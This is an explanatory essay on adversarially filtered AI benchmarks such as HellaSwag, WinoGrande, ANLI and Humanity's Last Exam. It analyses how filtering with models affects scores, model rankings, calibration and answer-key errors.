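This is good evidence that the wrong endings did more than exploit quirks of BERT-Large. The researchers restarted it from its original pretrained state in every round, so the next version could still catch an ending that had fooled the previous one by luck. That limits regression to the mean and favours endings that are difficult for this type of model in general. Weaker models would probably struggle with those too. The human filtering also reversed some of the model filter's effect, as the rise from 25.5% to 51.7% on the video captions shows.

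However, a filter can hurt the strongest model most and still leave it in first place, so BERT-Large's lead on HellaSwag doesn't rule out targeting. BERT-Large led ESIM+ELMo by about 27 points on SWAG but by only 14 on HellaSwag, because its score fell 39 points between the two tests while ESIM+ELMo's fell 26. The comparison is rough, because the tests draw on different material and ESIM+ELMo's HellaSwag score was already close to what guessing would produce.

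An ablation that changed only the filter model gives a cleaner estimate of this effect. The researchers filtered the WikiHow questions with BERT-Base, which has about a third as many parameters as BERT-Large. Without human filtering in either case, BERT-Large scored 63% on these questions, compared with 41.1% when it had done the filtering itself. Using the tested model as the filter therefore lowered its score by about 22 points.

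Zellers and colleagues, who wanted to know how difficult HellaSwag would be for stronger models, drew the opposite lesson from the 63%. They concluded that a model larger than the one used for filtering does better but does not solve the task. Both readings are fair. People scored 93.5% on the version filtered by BERT-Large, and if they did equally well on the version filtered by BERT-Base, the larger model would still trail them by roughly 30 points.

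Part of that remaining gap must come from the filtering too. Before any filtering, BERT-Large scored between 70% and 90% on WikiHow questions, depending on the length of the endings. If people would also have scored about 93.5% on the unfiltered questions, the original gap was between 4 and 24 points. After filtering with BERT-Large, it was 52 points. The filter therefore created at least half of the gap, and possibly nearly all of it, unless the unfiltered scores were misleading.

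### The case for the filter

Zellers and colleagues argue that the unfiltered scores were misleading because BERT was a "rapid surface learner" that picked up patterns specific to one dataset. In their view, filtering removed those patterns and showed that BERT had already lacked common sense.

The HellaSwag paper has evidence beyond the scrambled endings. BERT needed only 64 training questions to overtake ESIM+ELMo on SWAG, but more than 16,000 to approach human performance, which suggests that it was learning something about the test. This learning also transferred badly. A BERT-Large trained on SWAG scored 34.6% on HellaSwag, and 28% on the WikiHow questions, barely better than guessing. A person who can say what happens next in a video should be able to do the same for a set of instructions.

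SWAG's discriminator was designed to judge only style, but HellaSwag used BERT-Large, which processed the context together with the ending. The filter therefore replaced endings that BERT-Large could reject for any reason, including correct reasoning about the situation. If BERT-Large had rejected an ending because people don't blow-dry a dog before bathing it, the filter would have replaced that ending with one that it could not reject.

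In the ablation, filtering with SWAG's simple stylistic models lowered BERT-Large's accuracy only marginally, so the clues those models could detect explain little of its success on WikiHow. It may have relied on subtler clues, some understanding of the text, or both. The SWAG experiments show convincingly that BERT's 86.7% on SWAG overstated its common sense, but they don't establish its 47.3% on HellaSwag as the correct figure, which probably lies between the two.

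### A forecast of a billion hours

Zellers and colleagues also estimated how much computing a model would need to reach the human score. They converted the computing used to pretrain known models into hours on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and fitted a line relating accuracy to the logarithm of those hours. The line reached human level at 10^9 hours, or more than 100,000 years on a single card. They called the estimate rough and said it assumed no improvement in algorithms or hardware.

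Models matched human accuracy about three years later. In October 2022, Zhang, Wang and colleagues reported in *Task Compass* that their system scored 95.94% on the official test, compared with 95.60% for people and 94.87% for the previous best system. It combined three models built on DeBERTa-V3-Large, a successor to BERT. Each had about 567 million parameters, less than twice as many as BERT-Large. Most of the gain came from DeBERTa itself, which scored 95.1% on the validation questions after training on HellaSwag alone.

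The margin over people is too small to mean much. The human figure is based on 200 questions from each source, so its standard error is about one percentage point, three times the margin.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported a score of 95.3% for GPT-4, just below the human figure, and 85.5% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. GPT-4's prompt included ten worked examples, whereas the specialised systems had trained on about 40,000. OpenAI listed 85.6% as the best result from any outside system, although Zhang and colleagues had already published a higher score. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training compute, so nobody outside the company can compare GPT-4 with the forecast.

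The forecast assumed no better algorithms, so DeBERTa's arrival does not strictly refute it. But it was a poor guide to how far models were from human scores, probably partly because of the filter. Filtering with the strongest model lowered the highest scores most, which flattened the trend line and moved the point where it would reach the human score far into the future. Scores then rose rapidly, which fits the S-shaped curves described earlier.

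### What the items measure

A score of 95% might mean that models acquired common sense, or that they found new clues to the right answers. Zellers and colleagues foresaw the second possibility and proposed building another test in response, with the newer models as filters. Doubts about this kind of test date back to the year SWAG appeared. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) examined whether high scores on such benchmarks justify concluding that a system has common sense.

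Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, repeated the missing-context experiment on HellaSwag with newer models. They removed the question and left the endings. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. Replacing the question with Latin placeholder text gave similar results. On 18% of the items, all ten models in one comparison chose the correct ending without the question.

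The question does matter. When the researchers ranked the endings by probability, Qwen 2.5, a model with 32 billion parameters, scored 84% with the question and 62% without it. Even the lower score is far above the 25% expected from guessing, so the endings alone helped the model choose. One clue to the correct ending was its length. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, was right 72% of the time when the correct ending was the longest and 59% of the time when a wrong ending was the longest.

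Chizhov and colleagues also had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check the 10,042 validation items. It labelled 21.1% as having more than one equally good ending, 4.1% as having no plausible ending, and 3.7% as having a wrong official answer. The first figure looks too high, because people scored 95.7% on the validation set. If a fifth of the items had two or more equally good endings, people would have to guess on those and could score at most about 89%. Either Claude accepted too many machine-written endings as equally good, or people also used cues other than the meaning of the text.

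To repair the test, Chizhov and colleagues published GoldenSwag, a subset of 1,525 items without the faults they had found. They also dropped every item that at least seven of their ten models had answered correctly without the question, which is another filter based on what models can do. The smaller models now score below chance without the question because this filter removed many of the items they had guessed correctly, so their scores don't show that they are worse than guessing at judging endings.

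In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) examined a collection of benchmarks that includes HellaSwag, using eight copies of a 410-million-parameter model that differed only in the random seed for training. After adjustment for difficulty, the copies' results varied about three times as much on HellaSwag items as on those from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. Haupt and colleagues suggest that this is because HellaSwag's wrong endings were made to look plausible to weak models, so a small change in training can change which ending a model picks. Averaging over 10,000 items should smooth out much of this variation, but a small model's failure on any single item may be due to chance in one training run.

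The same study compared benchmark items with what 1,500 workers said they wanted from AI. Only 6% of the items' weight fell on kinds of work where workers welcomed both automation and AI assistance. That figure covers the whole collection, so adversarial filtering cannot be the cause, but it does affect how much a gap on these tests matters. Even if a model has a real weakness at choosing the next line of a video caption, an employer may learn little from it about the work that people want AI to do.

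## AFLite and model-in-the-loop collection: discarding what models solve

HellaSwag's filter mostly replaced wrong answer options, but two related methods discard whole questions. AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) deletes questions from a finished collection if simple models can predict their answers. In model-in-the-loop collection, people write questions while a model answers them, and the designers keep the ones it gets wrong.

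### How AFLite decides what to delete

*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced AFLite to build a larger and harder version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of 273 questions about what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too large," for example, "it" is the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small," "it" is the suitcase. Experts wrote the questions in pairs like this, known as twins, so that word association alone would not give the answers. By 2019 language models nevertheless scored about 90% on a variant of the test, and Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that the models had found shortcuts.

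They paid online workers to write 77,000 questions of this kind and kept the 53,000 that other workers judged valid. Then they applied AFLite:

1. Train RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on 6,000 of the questions, and set those aside.
2. Run the other 47,000 through this model once and store its representation of each, a list of numbers that the model computes from the text. The representations stay fixed from here on.
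3. Pick 10,000 questions at random and train a linear classifier, a very simple model, to predict the right answer from the representation. Test it on all the other questions. Do this 64 times with different random picks.
4. Give each question a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were correct.
5. Delete the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as they score at least 0.75.
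6. Repeat from step 3 until a round deletes fewer than 500.

This left 12,282 questions, of which 1,767 became the test. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on it, and a majority vote of three workers scored 94.0%.

A high predictability score means that other questions in the collection give away the answer. In one deleted pair, a monkey loves the balls and ignores the blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. A classifier can match the positive word to the thing the monkey likes. Matching positive words does not help with a surviving pair, in which Robert wakes at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" has less time to get ready for school in one version and more time in the other.

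However, a classifier might also succeed because RoBERTa's representation captures the meaning of the sentence and contains the answer. AFLite deletes the question either way. One result suggests that it deleted more than shortcuts. RoBERTa scored 74.7% on the filtered test after training on about 10,200 questions from the unfiltered collection, but did no better than guessing after training on the 9,248 training questions that survived filtering. The failure after filtering is nearly guaranteed, because AFLite deletes whatever allows one question to help with another. But the 74.7% score shows that RoBERTa learned something from the deleted questions that helped it answer the surviving ones, which would not have happened if it had learned only a quirk of the deleted questions.

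AFLite also broke up many twin pairs, because it scores each question separately. If a model picks the same answer for both twins, it gets one right and one wrong, and the filter may delete only the one the model got right. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the surviving questions have no twin. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half, and objects that many of the surviving sentences are not true Winograd schemas. It also reports that a system called UNICORN had reached 91.2% on WinoGrande "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". GPT-4 later scored 87.5% when given a few worked examples, according to *WinoWhat* (2025).

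### One model, ahead of people or behind them

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues applied AFLite to SNLI in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020). In SNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers filtered the dataset three times, each time using a different model's representations, and estimated human accuracy from the labels five annotators had given each pair.

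| Source of representations | RoBERTa | People | RoBERTa's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| no filter | 92.6% | 88.1% | +4.5 |
| ESIM+GloVe (weakest) | 78.9% | 82.3% | −3.4 |
| BERT | 71.4% | 80.3% | −8.9 |
| RoBERTa | 62.6% | 77.8% | −15.2 |

RoBERTa scores above people on the full SNLI set and far below them on the version filtered using RoBERTa. SNLI would therefore count as a strength in one profile of RoBERTa's abilities and a weakness in another. The filters also made the test harder for people, and Le Bras and colleagues concede that AFLite may delete questions that are genuinely easy, but people lost at most 10 points while RoBERTa lost 30.

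Not all of that loss comes from using RoBERTa to filter its own test. BERT scored 61.8% on the version filtered with BERT and 57.0% on the version filtered with RoBERTa, so filtering with a stronger model can lower a model's score more than filtering with the model itself.

### Writing questions until the model fails

AFLite can only delete existing questions. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people write new ones to fool a live model. Their test, usually called ANLI, uses the same three-way task as SNLI. A worker received a short passage and a target answer, such as "contradiction", and wrote a sentence to fit both. The model then answered, and the worker saw how much probability it gave to each option. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other workers checked each sentence that fooled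 the model, and only those that passed went into the test.

Other workers confirmed only 62% of the model's apparent errors in the first round and about half in the next two. Without this check, many items in the test would have had wrong answer keys.

The first round used BERT as the filter model. The second and third used groups of RoBERTa models also trained on questions from the earlier rounds. Nie and colleagues also tested one BERT model and one RoBERTa model trained only on SNLI and MNLI, a similar but more varied, unfiltered dataset.

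| Test | Filter model | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | none | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| ANLI round 1 | BERT | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| ANLI round 2 | RoBERTa | 28.9% | 25.4% |
| ANLI round 3 | RoBERTa | 28.8% | 22.1% |

RoBERTa leads BERT by 4 points on MNLI and by almost 48 on the questions that BERT got wrong during collection. It trails BERT on rounds 2 and 3, which consist of questions that other RoBERTa models got wrong. Both models score below the 33% expected from guessing on those two rounds, which is a sign of how the questions were chosen.

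ANLI also shows the selection effect unusually directly, because Nie and colleagues published the model's failure rate on everything the workers wrote. In round 2, the model gave the answer the worker intended about 83% of the time, even though the workers were trying to fool it. A RoBERTa with the same training scored 19.3% on the test set from that round. The two models are nearly the same, and most of the difference in scores comes from discarding the examples the model got right.

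Still, Nie and colleagues have good evidence that the failures reflected real weaknesses. In rounds 2 and 3, the worker faced a model chosen at random from the group on each turn, which made it hard to exploit the quirks of a single model, yet the scores fell below chance. The failures also had a pattern. Reasoning about numbers, often dates and ages, appeared in 38% of the round 1 questions they analysed and in fewer than 20% by round 3, after the models had trained on earlier rounds.

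Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, measured how much of this kind of failure is luck. Each question in their dataset, AdversarialQA, is about a passage, and the answer is a phrase from it. For each of three models, workers wrote 12,000 questions meant to fool it. Bartolo and colleagues then retrained each model ten times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and tested the new copies on the questions that had fooled the original.

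| Filter model | Original | Retrained copies | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF (weakest) | 0% | 11.6% | 62.6% |
| BERT | 0% | 18.9% | 63.9% |
| RoBERTa | 0% | 16.1% | 58.7% |

The scores count only exact matches with the official answer, which is partly why people score so low. Retraining alone closed between a fifth and a third of the gap to people, so that part of the gap came from accidents in one training run. Running the original model again would not have revealed this, since it would probably have given the same wrong answers. The rest of the gap is a weakness that all the retrained copies share, though better models did not always share it. For example, a RoBERTa trained on SQuAD, the ordinary dataset on which the filter models had trained, scored 48.9% on the questions that had fooled BiDAF.

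### Eighteen filter models

These studies tried at most three filter models each. In 2021 Jason Phang, Angelica Chen, William Huang and Samuel Bowman used 18 in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. Their experiment covered four datasets: SNLI, MNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. For each dataset they made 18 filtered versions of the test questions, one with each model's representations, and scored all 18 models on every version. They trained the models on the unfiltered training data, so only the test changed.

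Stronger filter models made the tests harder for almost every model. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test. After filtering with the strongest filter model, a large version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, when guessing would give 33%.

Model rankings on MNLI and SNLI also changed greatly depending on which strong model was used as the filter. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered tests may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the surviving questions may be so hard that every model is close to guessing and the order is due to chance.

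A rough calculation supports the second reading. If 1,000 questions survive and a model solves 40% of them, the standard error of its score is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. Eighteen models spread evenly between 35% and 45% would be only 0.6 points apart, so neighbours would often swap places by luck. The two common-sense tests also fit this reading, since most models stayed far above chance on them and stronger models still tended to rank higher, although the order varied.

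But luck can't explain why no model rose in rank on the version made with its own representations. Luck should raise a mid-ranked model about as often as it lowers it, yet all but the weakest models typically fell several places. Phang and colleagues found signs of the same effect in ANLI. On rounds 2 and 3, most of their models scored at chance and the largest DeBERTa models did better, while RoBERTa-Large, the type of model the workers had been trying to fool, scored well below chance.

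People also disagreed more about the surviving questions. Five annotators had labelled each MNLI question, and at least three had to agree for it to enter the dataset, so agreement can't fall below 60%. Agreement averaged 88.5% on the full test and 73.2% on the questions that survived the strongest filter. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

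The agreement figures are also a rough human baseline, because they show how often one annotator chose the official answer. On the full test, the best model scored 90.8%, about 2 points more than the average annotator. On the filtered test, the models trailed the annotators by at least 28 points. A new annotator would probably agree with the official answer a little less often, since the original five annotators' votes also decided that answer, but this would not close the gap.

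All 18 models were from the BERT generation and were trained separately for each task. Phang and colleagues left out generative models such as GPT-3. The mechanism should also apply to current models, but the size of the effect may be quite different.

### What else the filter removes

Bowman and George Dahl of Google had raised a more basic objection earlier in 2021, in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*. They argue that a test is valid only if it covers the full range of skills the task requires, and they are concerned that a filter removes the questions on skills its model already has.

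The loss also affects how later models are judged. Suppose the filter model handles negation perfectly and a new model does not. The new model's errors on negation will not lower its score, because the filter has removed those questions. A model can therefore rank first by making different errors from the filter model, without making fewer. Bowman and Dahl point out that a developer could aim for this by avoiding the filter model's training data.

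Some of this loss is visible in the datasets. AdversarialQA has fewer answers that are dates, names or numbers than SQuAD does, which Bartolo and colleagues attribute to models already being good at finding answers of the right type. Filtered SNLI has many more pairs in which neither sentence implies or contradicts the other, and fewer contradictions. In both datasets, the affected categories became rarer but did not disappear, so the loss is milder than the complete loss Bowman and Dahl warn about.

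Le Bras and colleagues would reply that AFLite removes mostly shortcuts, and they have three kinds of evidence. The first is that RoBERTa scored 72.0% on SNLI when it saw only the second sentence of each pair. Judging whether one sentence implies another requires reading both, so much of RoBERTa's 92.6% on the full task could have come from clues in the wording.

Their second piece of evidence is an artificial task with a known shortcut. They arranged points in concentric circles, had models classify each point by its circle, and added a false clue to three-quarters of the points. After AFLite, the accuracy of a linear model that depended on the clue fell from 83.5% to 50.7%, which is about chance. The accuracy of a more flexible model that could learn the circles fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. When the circles were closer together, though, the flexible model's accuracy fell from 83.8% to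 70.7%. It had also been using the clue, so some of that drop is a fair correction.

Third, Le Bras and colleagues trained one RoBERTa on all 550,000 SNLI pairs and another on the 182,000 that survived a milder filter, and tested both on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words point to the wrong answer. On one part of HANS, the model trained on filtered data scored 46.3% and the model trained on all the data scored 28.2%. A model trained on 182,000 randomly chosen pairs scored 19.6%. Filtering made little difference on most of the other outside tests.

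These results are convincing evidence that SNLI had shortcuts and that removing them can improve a training set. They are weaker evidence that filtering improves a test set. RoBERTa had learned a great deal from ordinary text before it was trained on SNLI, so it could probably keep a skill that the filtered training data no longer exercised, but a score on a filtered test doesn't reflect skills the test no longer covers.

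Bowman and Dahl prefer to draw test questions at random, label them more carefully and use many more of them. This is expensive because, once models are very accurate, a random sample is mostly questions they all solve. By their account, detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many questions as detecting one from 80% to 81%. They estimate that 500,000 questions with ten labels each would cost over $1 million, even on optimistic assumptions. Filtering is attractive mainly because it avoids this cost.

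### Deleting what every model solves

A later method gets much of the saving while changing the rankings far less. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (Gupta, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes filtering with seven leading open models from different organisations, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2. The researchers deleted 90% of the easy questions, defined as those that all seven models answered correctly with a confidence above 0.8. They also deleted near-duplicates and questions that all seven answered correctly and confidently from the options alone, which they took as a sign that the models had seen those questions in training.

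SMART filtering cut ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles, by 68.9%, from 3,530 questions to 1,097. This hardly changed the ranking of 29 models. Kendall's tau between the rankings before and after filtering was 0.951, on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical), so only about 10 of the 406 pairs of models switched order.

This is compatible with the reshuffling that Phang and colleagues found, because the two filters delete different questions. If every model solves all the deleted questions, each loses the same number of correct answers. A model that scored s on the full test, from which the filter deletes a share r, now scores

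(s − r) / (1 − r)

This formula is the same for every model and rises with s, so the models' ranking can't change. If the filter deletes 60 of 100 questions, all of which every model solved, a model that solved 90 drops to 75% and one that solved 80 drops to 50%. AFLite, however, deletes the questions that one model's representations make predictable, including some that other models get wrong. Those other models lose fewer correct answers than the filter model does, so they move up relative to it.

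The guarantee covers only the seven filter models and only the easy questions, but models that fail a question that is easy for all seven are usually weak and already near the bottom of the ranking. SMART filtering also leaves scores well above chance. Eleven models for which Gupta and colleagues list scores got between 52% and 83% on the filtered ARC, where guessing would give about 25%, so luck had less influence on the ranking.

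Filtering can change an individual model's profile even when the ranking of models stays the same. In the example above, the gap between the two models grew from 10 points to 25. SMART filtering also shifted the coverage of MMLU, the test of academic and professional knowledge, by removing 73% of the questions on high-school government and politics but only 4% of those on abstract algebra. If each subject had started with 100 questions, 27 would remain in politics and 96 in algebra, so algebra would count for more than three times as much as politics in the overall score.

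Filtering can change which test a model does best on. Qwen2-72B scored 93.9% on the full ARC and 88.5% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. After SMART filtering, it scored 83.0% on ARC and 84.5% on CommonsenseQA. The order also reversed for two of the other ten models, Qwen-7B and Gemma-7B, because the filter removed about twice as large a share of ARC as of CommonsenseQA.

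## Humanity's Last Exam: a gate made of current models

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a test of expert academic knowledge, released in January 2025 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models. They filtered its questions with the leading models of late 2024, whereas the filter models in the previous section are small by today's standards. The leading models scored between 3% and 8%, and the two organisations described a marked gap between AI and human experts. In November 2026 a newer model scored 74.2%.

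The questions cover more than 100 subjects, and 41% of them are mathematics. Many are too hard for almost anyone. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports, and another asks for a translation of the Palmyrene script on a Roman tombstone. HLE differs in this from HellaSwag, which was designed to be easy for people.

### How a question got in

Nearly 1,000 people wrote questions for the exam, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Phan and colleagues describe a process with four steps:

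1. The writer enters a question with its answer and a worked solution, and several models try to answer it. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempt every question. Two more OpenAI models, o1-mini and o1-preview, attempt the questions that have no image.
2. A question that asks for an exact answer goes forward only if every model fails. Multiple-choice questions have a looser rule.
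3. Between one and three reviewers with graduate degrees grade the question and suggest improvements.
4. Organisers and expert reviewers pick questions for the exam from those that did well in the first review.

The models in the first step form a gate, and no question reaches a human reviewer without passing it.

Multiple-choice questions, about a quarter of the exam, need a looser rule because models can guess. If six models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right 74% of the time, so a rule requiring all six to fail would reject most questions the models knew nothing about. Phan and colleagues describe the looser rule in two ways, saying in the main text that the models must on average do worse than random guessing and in the appendix that all but one must fail.

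The two wordings give the same result for a text question with five options, because one right answer from six models is 17%, below the 20% expected from guessing. They give different results for questions with images, because only four models attempt those and one right answer out of four is 25%. They also differ for text questions with six or more options. In both cases the appendix's wording lets more questions through.

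The makers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the gate and went to reviewers. One question could account for several attempts, because writers could change it and try again. The makers encouraged this when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. A writer might then add answer options, for example. The figures therefore don't show that the models solved 57,000 other questions, or 81% of the total. If all the writers kept revising until the models failed, the 70,000 attempts could have come from 13,000 questions with five or six versions each, and the gate would have permanently rejected none of them.

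Judging by the total, at least one model probably gave the right answer on most attempts, even though experts were trying to stump them. That is much better than 3% to 8%, even allowing for the fact that up to six models tried each question. The total doesn't show how often each model succeeded on its own, so the ANLI calculation can't be repeated with the HLE figures.

Reviewers then narrowed the 13,000 submissions to 6,000 candidates, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the *Nature* version of the paper (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and HLE Contributors Consortium, 2026). The makers drew the 2,500 public questions and a private set from these candidates. They hold back the private set to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public one. Reviewers judged whether questions were clear, closed-ended and difficult, but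 no step kept a question because people could answer it.

Prize money also shaped the pool of questions by rewarding people for finding model failures, since only questions that passed the gate could win. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author.

The exam first had 3,000 questions and continued to change after its release. Scale AI offered bounties to people who found serious errors. When a model could solve a question only with web search, the makers checked the question by hand and deleted it if the answer was easy to find. This second filter tested what models could do with a tool rather than what they knew, though Phan and colleagues say that it barely changed the scores.

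### Scores at launch

Phan and colleagues tested the gate models again on the finished exam, along with models that had played no part in the gate.

| Model | In the gate? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | no | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | no | 13.4% |

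Most of these scores come from rerunning the gate models, like the scores calculated earlier for the Beta pools. The models had failed nearly every question the first time, and they solved a few on the rerun, partly by chance. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design. They could have removed the newly solved questions too, but chose not to filter that strongly. They also warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

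The scores are low even compared with guessing. Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of the exam and have at least five options, so a program that guessed on those and left the rest blank would score at most 4.8% on average. Three of the four gate models scored below 4.8%. The true guessing score is lower because some questions have more than five options, but GPT-4o, at 2.7%, probably still fell below it. Filtering also pushed scores below chance on ANLI.

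Grok 2, which was not part of the gate, scored about the same as GPT-4o, which suggests that the questions were difficult for that whole generation of models. If the gate had mainly selected questions that exploited quirks of its own models, outside models would have scored much higher. DeepSeek-R1 scored only half a point higher than o1, which many people at the time considered comparable to it, and the difference was well within the margin of error of about one point on each score. On ANLI's first round, by contrast, RoBERTa scored far higher than BERT, the filter model.

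The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. It answered only the text questions, but that explains at most part of its lead over o1. About 14% of HLE questions have images, so even if o1 had failed all of them, its score on the text questions would have been at most 8.0 / 0.86, or 9.3%. The remaining lead of at least four points could mean that the gate lowered o1's score, or that o3-mini was better at this kind of question. o3-mini was a newer reasoning model, and mathematics is the exam's largest subject.

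A later result also suggests that the gate only weakly targeted the particular models in it. Claude 4 Sonnet, which came out after the exam and so could not have been in the gate, scored 7.8%, the same as o1 within the margin of error. Requiring several models from three companies to fail probably helped limit the targeting, because one model's quirk was not enough to get an exact-answer question through. The requirement cannot remove failures that all the companies' models share, and these shared failures keep scores low for models outside the gate.

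### Overconfidence on questions chosen for failure

HLE also prompts each model to state how confident it is. Calibration error is roughly the typical gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. At launch, it was 83 percentage points for o1 and 89 for GPT-4o. Phan and colleagues concluded that models fail to recognise when a question exceeds their abilities.

Filtering can produce the same result with a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gives 80% confidence for each, and gets 800 right. If a designer keeps only the 200 it missed, and the model repeats the same answers and confidence, its accuracy is zero. Its calibration error rises from zero to 80 percentage points even though the model hasn't changed.

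This is probably only part of the explanation. DeepSeek-R1 was outside the gate and still had a calibration error of 73 points. Its failures overlap with those of the gate models, so the filter affects it too, but less directly. GPT-5, which came out later in 2025, had a calibration error of 50 points at an accuracy of 25.3%. Some of the overconfidence was very likely real, though a test built from questions that models got wrong exaggerates it.

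### The missing human score

Phan and colleagues report no human score on HLE, and the often-quoted expert score of about 90% has no clear source. The "marked gap" between AI and experts is therefore the difference between a measured AI score and an assumed human one.

The assumption is reasonable in that an expert wrote each question and presumably knew the answer, but no single person is an expert in every subject on the exam. A scholar of ancient Semitic languages might translate the Palmyrene inscription and then get nearly all the mathematics questions wrong. One expert taking the whole exam could easily score below o1's 8.0%, while a large panel whose members each answered only questions in their own specialty might well get most of them right.

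In the jaggedness index, whether a model's z-score is positive or negative depends on whether the model is compared with individual experts or with a panel. In January 2025, o1 may have scored above the average individual expert on HLE, but it scored far below a panel. The launch scores had no human baseline, so they can't show that models were uneven by human standards.

The makers' own checks are the closest thing to a measurement of human performance. They recruited students from leading American universities to solve samples of 200 questions in full. When a student flagged an error, the student, the question's author and the organisers discussed it until they agreed. After a second round, the makers estimated that experts disagree with the official answer on 15.4% of the public questions. This does not imply a human score of 84.6%, because the estimate is based on which answers survived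 discussion, not on how many questions a student could answer alone.

### Faulty answers

The 15.4% also matters because questions with wrong answer keys pass any filter that selects for model failure and accumulate among the questions that remain. HLE's makers did not expect reviewers to verify each solution in full, so the reviewers were unlikely to catch every wrong key. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts spent only a few minutes on each question.

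In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, published an audit of the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. An AI agent searched the scientific literature for evidence about each official answer, and independent experts also took part in the review (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

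The makers responded with their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and found disagreement on about 18%. They attribute much of the difference to the counting rule. If one dissenting reviewer is enough to mark a question as faulty, their figure rises to 25%, close to FutureHouse's 30%. They add that some questions draw on a contributor's unpublished laboratory experience, which a literature search cannot confirm, and that some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible option. These are fair objections to FutureHouse's figure, but the makers' procedure can undercount faulty questions, because question writers who join the discussion can talk a reviewer out of a valid complaint.

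HLE's physics questions have also been checked independently. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, needed physics problems for a study of how well AI models spot errors in reasoning. They started with 228 HLE questions in physics and related fields, kept those that had no image and required an exact answer, and removed the ones that tested only recall. Of the 99 questions left, 16 had official answers that turned out, on close review, to be incorrect or physically impossible.

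Yeadon and colleagues set aside nine of the 99 questions for a pilot study and dropped another 11 because the questions themselves were defective. Three of these described imaginary universes whose rules were too loose to give a unique answer. Another, about how repeated stress wears out a material, required the solver to assume a maximum number of cycles. The official answer used 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice. Since 14 of the 16 wrong answers belonged to questions that stayed in the study, between 25 and 27 of the 99 questions were defective or had a wrong answer.

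The gate does not necessarily account for all the errors in the highest estimates. Phan and colleagues say that 15.4% is in line with other well-known benchmarks, many of which used no filter. Graduate-level questions are also hard to write and check. Without a sample of the rejected questions, nobody can say how much of the error rate was already present in the pool and how much the gate added by concentrating flawed questions.

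### What happened when the answers changed

The best evidence on this point comes from the largest revision, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). This project at the Chinese technology company Alibaba examined all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and its answer, several models attempted the question eight times, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. Two independent teams proposed corrections for faulty questions that seemed repairable.

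The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and could not settle the validity of the other 689. More of the exam may have been sound than the 27% accepted unchanged, because many of the repairs changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect scoring. Many of the unsettled questions also come from engineering, the humanities and other fields where the team could not reliably check answers.

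Zhai and colleagues then tested current models on the text questions before and after the repairs. The last three columns below separate items whose question or answer changed from items where neither did. The paper doesn't report scores on the unchanged items, but they can be calculated from the other scores. Each model's total score rose by roughly 26% of its gain on the changed items, so those items must make up about 26% of the text questions.

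| Model | Whole exam, before | Whole exam, after | Changed items, before | Changed items, after | Unchanged items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

All the models gained, and their order stayed the same. The errors had lowered scores generally, without favouring one company.

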